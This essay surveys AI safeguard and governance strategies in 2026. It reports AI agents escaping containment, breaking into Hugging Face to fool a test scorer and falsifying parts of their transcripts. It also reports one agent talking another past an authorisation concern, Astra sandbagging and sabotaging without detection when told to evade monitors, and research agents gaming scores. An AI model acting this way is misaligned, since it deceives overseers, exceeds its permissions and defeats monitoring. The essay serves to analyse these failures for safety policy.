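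Exercises and real emergencies provide better evidence, but there have been few of either for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that efforts to build societal resilience are uneven and largely untested.

### The problem of ordinary administration

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to rely on resilience, but they admit that governments have done little to build it. In their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they blame the ordinary process of making and carrying out policy. To build resilience, lawmakers must fund it, agencies must work together, and someone must collect warnings and pass them to hospitals, schools and power companies. They think decades of added procedures and veto points have made the US government bad at all of this.

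If a programme needs approval from ten offices, and each independently has a 90% chance of approving it, the programme has a 35% chance of getting through. If the offices consider it one after another and take two months each, approval takes 20 months even when they all agree.

This explains why officials are drawn to restrictions on AI companies. The president can order some of them alone, and the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan note that Washington hasn't acted even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

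Congress is a recent example of how hard it can be to expand oversight of AI. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, after a campaign in which more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Yet *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House committee on AI because it would take work from their own committees. Some House members have formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of serious AI incidents and advise Congress, but it cannot compel companies to explain what happened.

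Kapoor and Narayanan's argument can also count against their own position. If the government is as bad at ordinary policy as they believe, a country that relies on resilience may never become resilient. A restriction that needs only a president's signature might then be the more realistic protection, even if it lasts just a few months.

Restrictions also need competent officials, so the weakness Kapoor and Narayanan describe is a problem for both strategies. The United States limits exports of advanced chips to China, and Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether a Singapore company, Megaspeed, was smuggling them. Lau and colleagues report that after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, but it didn't add Megaspeed to its export blacklist until 23 November 2026. Even a control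 on one product, sold mainly by one company, depended on slow administration.

Institutions act quickly when the danger is obvious and the person in charge has the authority to respond. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language many sites use, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. An agency can switch off a website with one decision, but replacing the software behind it requires a budget, a contract and staff, which the agency can't arrange in a day unless it prepared them beforehand.

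### Can AI make institutions more capable?

Institutions could keep up more easily if AI did some of their work. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argue for speeding up uses of AI that help society handle the dangers of other uses. Some would improve judgement, such as tools for forecasting or checking claims. Others would help people cooperate, for instance by finding terms two rivals could accept or verifying that both are keeping an agreement.

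This is differential development within AI. It is feasible because a general model isn't automatically a good forecasting or negotiating tool. Somebody has to collect suitable data, build the surrounding software, pay for computing and persuade people to use the result. A funder can speed up one application by supporting this work, without waiting for a better model. But the tools are dual-use. A negotiating assistant that helps two governments agree on inspections could also help two companies fix prices.

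Governments also have to adopt the tools. Vaintrob warns in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) that if the US government adopts AI much more slowly than companies do, it may be unable to respond to the problems AI causes. Some caution is reasonable, since people can't choose whether to deal with a tax office or court, and its mistakes can harm them.

The best results so far come from narrow tasks that people can check. The British government used a tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a consultation on the water industry. It said in October 2025 that the tool took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

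The time people spend on checking and judgement limits how much AI can increase an institution's capacity. Suppose a regulator spends eight hours reading the documents in each case and two hours deciding. If AI makes the reading ten times faster, each case takes 2.8 hours instead of ten, so the regulator can handle 3.6 times as many. Even if the reading took no time, the regulator could handle only five times its original caseload. If the number of cases doubled every four months, it would exceed that capacity in a little over nine months. The government would then have to hire more people or let AI make some of the decisions.

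Broader tools have had less convincing results. In a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024, 20,000 British officials reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of Copilot more closely and found no robust evidence that the time saved made staff more productive. In the United States, staff at the Food and Drug Administration told CNN in July 2025 that the agency's assistant, Elsa, sometimes cited studies that didn't exist. Models have improved a great deal since then, but officials still have to read the original document when they can't trust a summary.

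Some evidence suggests that AI can help people agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), small groups in Britain discussed divisive political questions, and an AI system drafted statements for each group and revised them in response to criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The advantage was modest, and the participants had nothing to lose by agreeing. Governments negotiating limits on AI have secrets and strong interests to protect, so the result may not carry over to them.

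### Crowd-written notes and the cost of delay

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, shows how a protective institution can work well and still arrive too late. Volunteers write short corrections or explanations for misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. Its basic model predicts each rating as

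rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

If only one political side likes a note, the model attributes the high ratings mainly to the note's slant. If both sides like it, the model gives it a high helpfulness score, and X normally publishes it once that score reaches 0.40. This makes it harder for one group to control the system. It also delays publication, because enough people from different sides have to rate the note first.

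*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) studied about 40,000 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes. It compared the spread of posts that received a published note with estimates of how the same posts would have spread without one. People reposted them 46% less after the note appeared, but the reduction over each post's whole lifetime was only about 12%.

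The difference is due to delay. If a note always cuts later reposts by 46%, the total effect depends on how many of the reposts are still to come:

| Share of reposts still to come when the note appears | Total reduction |
|---|---|
| 100% | 46% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 25% | 12% |
| 10% | 5% |

A 12% reduction therefore suggests that about three quarters of the reposts had happened before the notes appeared, so publishing the same notes immediately could make them almost four times as effective. These estimates are approximate, because notes may work better on some posts than on others.

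De, Bakker and colleagues report in *Supernotes* that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show any. If notes reduce reposts by 12% on the remaining 9%, the average reduction across all these posts is about 1%. Some of the posts don't deserve a correction, but the 1% figure fits the result of *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024), which found no evidence that introducing the system reduced engagement with misleading posts overall. Chuai and colleagues suggest that notes may come too late to affect the early stage, when posts spread fastest.

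AI could help with both delay and coverage. De and colleagues used a language model to combine several proposed notes into new versions, then chose the ones that a second model predicted people from different sides would find helpful. In an experiment on 100 posts, participants preferred the AI-written version to the best existing note 75% of the time. In July 2025, X began a pilot that let AI programs submit notes, though human raters still decided which notes appeared.

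Writing Community Notes faster won't get them published in time if the raters are the bottleneck. Adding many AI-written notes could even slow publication by spreading the same number of ratings more thinly. X could let AI rate the notes too, but then publication would no longer show that people who usually disagree had accepted a note, which is the main reason to trust it.

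## Which safeguard designs grow stronger as capability grows?

To grow with AI, a safeguard needs a source of strength that grows too, which the volunteers behind Community Notes may not provide. Five designs differ in what that source is:

| Design | What makes it stronger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing, once it is in place | Refusal training in a published open-weight model |
| Revised from time to time | A decision to update it | A company's safety policy |
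| Tied to a trigger | A test result that reaches a set level | Extra security for models that can find serious software flaws |
| Proportional | More activity, which brings more money or staff | A levy on AI sales |
| AI-powered | Better AI models | AI agents that look for safer training methods |

### Fixed safeguards and periodic revision

A fixed safeguard such as an air filter can be enough if the danger it blocks doesn't change as AI becomes more capable. Safeguards inside an AI model rarely face such a fixed danger, and a developer can't update the copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge before release, a technique called unlearning. But researchers have reversed unlearning by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025).

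Companies that keep their models private can continue training them against new attacks. This has helped only a little with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. In 2025, attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each had only a 6.7% chance of success.

Periodic revision keeps pace with capability only if it happens often enough. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum time between its full assessments of a model from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. Anthropic has recently revised the policy itself much more often, and lists three new versions between April and May 2026. A revision can also weaken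 a safeguard, as critics said of the version Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold ties safeguards to test results rather than dates. The developer describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests each new model for it, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that has it. Bengio and colleagues found that at least 12 companies had such policies by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. California, New York and the EU built on these policies in their AI laws, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

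OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical level for hacking. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when somebody gives it only a general goal.

A threshold is useful only while tests can still measure the model's capability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. Such assessments need skilled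 people, and the developer makes the final judgement about its own product.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Somebody also has to act when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

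Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

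The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could help experts develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends protection that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat. For its own models, it promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more uses. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

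Version 3.0 still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good. Neither promise covers a close race with one careless rival, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so nobody knows whether it would have kept the original pledge under pressure.

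### Did thresholds or incidents stop OpenAI?

OpenAI halted some of its work several times in 2026 without waiting for its rivals.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Its models' break-in at Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
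| By 18 August | Paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | The break-in and the early evidence about Astra |
| 1–3 September | Classed Astra as Critical, then released it with limits on advanced hacking | The threshold |
| Late September | Paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |

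Incidents, rather than test results, prompted most of the pauses. The July halt came before the test results that OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August. The September pause followed an escape through a configuration error, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to both test results and a break-in, but two weeks later the company linked it only to the break-in.

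The threshold had more influence on the conditions for continuing. OpenAI moved Astra's training and testing into its most strictly isolated environments, and at first offered the model's advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. It also trained Astra to refuse more. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first saying it might be Critical.

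But OpenAI got no warning of the July break-in from the threshold. The models that broke into a real company were all below it, since Astra, the first model OpenAI classed as Critical, wasn't involved. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but it hadn't monitored all of its research in the same way. Thresholds measure what a model can do, which is a poor guide to whether it will stay within its limits or whether anyone is watching it.

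Critical is also the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so a model much stronger than Astra wouldn't automatically trigger anything more. OpenAI says it will extend the framework. Its pauses are evidence that a company can stop for a week or two while its competitors carry on, but we can't infer much from them about whether it would stop for months.

### Levies, insurance and liability

OpenAI's monitoring is an example of a proportional safeguard. A detector that uses little computing checks the model's internal activity as it writes each fragment of text, and passes suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. The system uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, so tripling the work triples the monitoring. The last step still depends on people. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish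 within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

A levy on AI companies could fund public oversight in a similar way. IFP estimates that the US testing centre needs $84 million a year, about 0.012% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. A tiny levy would therefore be enough, but one based on sales could fail to keep up with the use of AI. Suppose a government takes 0.1% of a company's $10 billion of AI sales, or $10 million. If customers use the company's models four times as much a year later, at a quarter of the price, the levy still raises $10 million, but regulators have four times as much use to oversee. A levy on sales would also raise nothing from people who run free open-weight models on their own computers.

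**Compulsory insurance** gives developers a reason to prevent harm, as it did for boiler owners. If a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 million loss, a fair premium is $100,000 a year. A safeguard that halves the chance saves $50,000 a year, provided the insurer can tell that the risk has fallen. This works less well for the largest harms, because the insurer may be unable to pay. If an AI model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, the expected cost is $100 million a year. But if the developer and its insurer could pay only $10 billion between them, their own expected cost is $1 million a year, and they have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

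Liability has the same weakness, since a court can't collect more than the developer has. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. If the developer in the pandemic example caused one such accident a year on average, an extra $100 million in damages each time would cover the full expected cost. The court would have to estimate how close each accident came to a catastrophe, which is very difficult. The proposal also works only if smaller accidents happen first, and they may not in the case of AI-assisted biological attacks.

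American officials have barely begun to act on liability. In October 2026 the president created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. One of its tasks is to consider whether existing liability law can hold AI companies responsible, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due by early February 2027.

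### The White House accord and outside auditors

The voluntary accord of 29 September 2026 relies on audits. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the four layers of control that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) agreed to. Each company will monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An external auditor will assess the controls, and an independent board committee will oversee both. The accord has no penalties, and the companies agreed only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

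By early December the main result was a timetable. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim for their board committees to meet by the end of January to review compliance. None of these steps requires an auditor to publish anything. Regular meetings to set standards may also create legal trouble, because plaintiffs have already filed competition lawsuits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

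Two of the companies have also promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from the work, but a 2026 pilot review by two other evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, supports its case. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

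Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, and METR will publish its results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against choosing firms that have other significant business with the company they assess.

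The companies and evaluators have also disagreed about publication. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it can comment on and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. A company's trade secrets may include facts that outsiders need to judge the risk.

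On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic on employee-level access.

Audits will grow stronger as AI advances only if auditing capacity grows too. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making development decisions. Few people are qualified to do this work, and one measure under discussion would bar embedded evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. This would protect trade secrets but worsen the shortage of evaluators.

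### Automated alignment researchers

AI could strengthen safeguards more directly by doing the research behind them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open-weight models. These included deception, telling users what they want to hear, giving in to jailbreaks and revealing private information.

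For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score from a separate program. It then shared the result with the other four and tried again. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

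A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a test achieves half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. If a method achieves half of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 33% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't do well by improving only some of the results.

The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. They also worked on a test that the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they largely preserved the models' scores in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following.

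Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers couldn't test their ideas and improve them, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Even if all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have produced better ideas with more time. The experiment is stronger evidence that agents can cheaply search for promising methods once people have chosen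 good tests than that they outperform researchers.

To keep pace, safeguards would also need to work on models more capable than the AI that develops them. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the behaviour of an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. The improved model scored 65% on an audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were almost equal on Epoch AI's index of general capability, at 156 and 158, so the trial provides little evidence about much larger gaps.

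The method also needs a test for each kind of bad behaviour. Agents can't reduce a failure that nobody has noticed, and some failures may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, which would make each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method so that it could score higher by chance. Agents that hid their cheating more carefully might have escaped notice.

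AI can also test security, and stronger models should be better at it. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents used previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training on 1 October.

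### When better models are harder to monitor

Greater capability can also weaken a safeguard. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use monitors to read it for signs of deception or sabotage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage.

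OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides secret messages in ordinary text, and found that it usually behaves better than Sol when nobody tells it to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Some of that drop could come from the weaker monitoring, since monitors have less to flag when a model reveals less. Tests of what the models did are more convincing. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, though we can't rule out that Astra recognised the trap.

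In studies of weaker systems overseeing stronger ones, the oversight generally helps but catches less as the gap in ability grows. A developer can narrow the gap by using its newest model as the monitor, but the two models may share blind spots. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

### The arithmetic of several layers

Since every safeguard misses something, developers use several in series, a strategy called defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues describe layers that begin with a model's training, continue with filters and monitoring, and end with society's ability to withstand harm. If three layers each miss 10% of harmful attempts and fail independently, the share that gets through all of them is

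0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of attempts defeat all three layers for a common reason, such as a trick that fools every AI model the developer uses. The layers still fail independently on the other 95%, so the share that gets through is

5% + 95% × 0.1% ≈ 5.1%

The common weakness lets through about 50 times as many attempts, and adding more of the same protection hardly helps:

| Safeguards | Share that gets through |
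|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers, with 5% of attempts defeating all of them | 5.1% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer that also misses 10% of the rest | 5.01% |
| Three layers with the same common weakness, but each misses only 5% of the rest | 5.01% |
| The original three layers, with the common weakness cut to 2.5% | 2.6% |

Even independent layers of safeguards may not stop an automated attacker. If 0.1% of attempts get through, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. So developers also need to detect repeated attempts and block the people or agents making them.

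Layers are more likely to fail independently if they rely on different information. One monitor can read a model's written reasoning while another inspects its internal activity and a third watches network traffic. Layers should also work in different ways. A computer with no network connection can contain an agent without anyone judging what the agent intends. Chen and colleagues used the same model, Opus 4.8, as the researcher, the reviewer of its code and the detector of cheating, so one blind spot could have affected all three. But they also used the operating system to block the agents' access to the final test data, which didn't depend on the model's judgement.

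The layers should also be controlled separately, so that one stolen password or faulty service can't disable them all. OpenAI says it designed its new network controls so that compromising one service isn't enough to reach the internet.

Developers have to test the layers together, because separate tests can't reveal a common weakness. Three layers that each miss 10% of attempts could still let 10% through if they all miss the same ones. OpenAI's agents escaped its research environments in September, but the company says they found no route they could easily use while hiding from the monitors. The flaw METR and Redwood found was in the monitoring itself. An agent that combined such a flaw with a route to the internet could have defeated both layers. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified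 the repairs.

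## Does defence still work when the threat is the AI itself, or the defender?

OpenAI's safeguards had to contain the company's own models, but most proposals for defence assume the attacker is a person using AI as a tool. An AI system could also act against its developers' wishes with no criminal involved. Some protections work just as well in that case because they don't depend on who is attacking.

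| Protection | Does it work against an AI system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired or memory-safe software | Yes | Nobody can exploit a flaw that no longer exists |
| Screening of DNA orders | Largely | The system needs somebody to make the molecule, though it might impersonate a real customer |
| Filters for indoor air | Yes | They catch a pathogen whoever released it |
| Vetting of users | No | It checks the customer, not the model |
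| Refusal training | Not reliably | The danger arises because training has failed |
| AI monitors | Sometimes | A monitor may share the weaknesses of the model it watches |
| Fines and prison sentences | Only through the developer | A program has no money or liberty to lose |

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented test of these protections is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off many of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which were probably impossible.

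Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They took credentials and some internal data from Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which also gives most of these dates:

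| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to the message board, but they decided not to stop the test |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over a shared service, and shut it down |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed testing, and agents reached the internet again |
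| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert prompted OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and began containment |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI shut down one more version from the same family |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its security system uses a language model to separate serious alarms from routine ones, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains. The company didn't know whose agents had broken in. OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data.

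OpenAI began containment 12 days after the agents regained internet access, and 23 days after the alert of 27 June. It shut down the last related version three weeks after the agents got out. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain control of an OpenAI service, then took over a research cluster.

### What the investigators concluded

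Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The transcripts suggested that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce the test's answers, but they expected the scorer to reject any answer they had got by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the answers, in an account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

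Wijk and colleagues had much better evidence about motive than Hugging Face did, but it was incomplete. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential details. They also left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so a monitor that trusts an agent's own record of its actions can miss some of what the agent did.

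OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and concludes that safeguards must work as fast as the agents do. The company's technical report adds that nobody should rely on a single control, because agents may find flaws unknown to the defenders. OpenAI had tested the environment meant to contain its agents, but they escaped through such flaws.

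OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it didn't run them on this test. It says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That probably overstates how well the monitors would catch future attacks, because OpenAI improved them after this incident and the next one may look different.

In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software made a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. The same reduction would still have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and each could have shared its discoveries with others.

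OpenAI concluded that the attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Training had taught the models some restraint, and several agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part. Another agent stopped because it thought an action was unauthorised, but within six minutes a fellow agent told it to go ahead, and it carried on. An AI monitor built from the same model might give in to similar pressure.

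### When the system is far more capable than its defenders

The July agents were skilled, but people could still detect them, read their reasoning and shut them down. The pessimistic argument is that these measures would fail against a system far more capable than its defenders. Defenders can only block the routes they know about, and such a system would find others. It might also hide its reasoning and persuade people to help it. If it took control permanently, nobody could use what they had learned to build a better defence.

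In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, even an unlimited attacker fails once the defender has repaired every flaw, so greater capability doesn't defeat every possible defence. But the model covers only software flaws. An AI system on a disconnected computer could still persuade an employee to connect it, or behave well until people found it useful enough to want to connect it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, how a small lead could become decisive. If all AI systems grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their capabilities stays the same, but if their growth rates rise with capability, the leader pulls away. Suppose each system's growth rate is proportional to its capability, the defenders' system grows by 10% a year at first, and a hostile system starts 10% ahead. The hostile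 system is 22% ahead after five years, 83% ahead after eight and 11 times as capable after nine. Nobody knows whether AI will grow this way, but if it does, defenders who start slightly behind may soon be unable to catch up.

Supporters of early defences reply that a defence doesn't have to last forever, because it can hold off today's systems while researchers learn to make the next ones safer. They add that failed attacks show researchers what to fix. The Hugging Face attack was survivable and left evidence, so OpenAI could learn from it. The company then isolated its agents more strictly and began to train its models to stop when a task is impossible.

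This reply depends on dangerous systems failing visibly before they become too capable to stop. A sudden jump in capability could remove that warning. People also have to act on the evidence, which OpenAI's staff didn't do on 27 June. A defence that has held against weaker systems may give its owners false confidence about stronger ones. Early defences are worth having because they give alignment research more time, but they can't replace it.

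### The vulnerable world hypothesis

If defence might fail, governments could try to prevent attacks by controlling people instead. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known case for considering this. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks it has avoided a black one by luck rather than care.

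His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but physicists didn't know this before they studied the problem. If bombs had been easy to make, governments couldn't have kept the method secret for long or removed all the glass and metal from the world.

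The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

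- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when national security is at stake.
- People and states have varied motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The first and third features are enough to make an easily built weapon disastrous. If 100 million people could build one and one in a million would use it, there would be 100 attackers. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the police would need a 99.9% chance of stopping each one. A black ball could also lead governments to cause a disaster, for example if a new weapon gave a large advantage to whichever state struck first.

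The danger can end if somebody invents an affordable protection. If no protection is possible, as Bostrom thinks may be true of nuclear weapons, the world stays vulnerable for as long as it has the dangerous technology. In that case, differential development can only delay the danger.

Bostrom concludes that surviving black balls in general would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. Policing against weapons that anyone can build would have to include real-time surveillance of everyone in the world, and in some scenarios this would have to be in place before anyone invents the weapon. Stronger global governance would address dangers that states create for each other. He also lists narrower measures against biological weapons, such as licences, background checks and limiting the supply of DNA to a few closely monitored companies.

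He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that he has shown it to be true. He also says that whether more surveillance or a world government would be desirable depends partly on considerations outside the scope of his paper.

### The danger of a powerful protector

Liberals object that such powers are themselves a grave danger. A government that can stop any small group from building a weapon can also stop one from organising an opposition. Its officials have the same varied motives as everyone else, and nobody outside the system could restrain them. If a world government with total surveillance had a 0.5% chance each year of becoming a tyranny that nobody could remove, the chance over a century would be about 39%.

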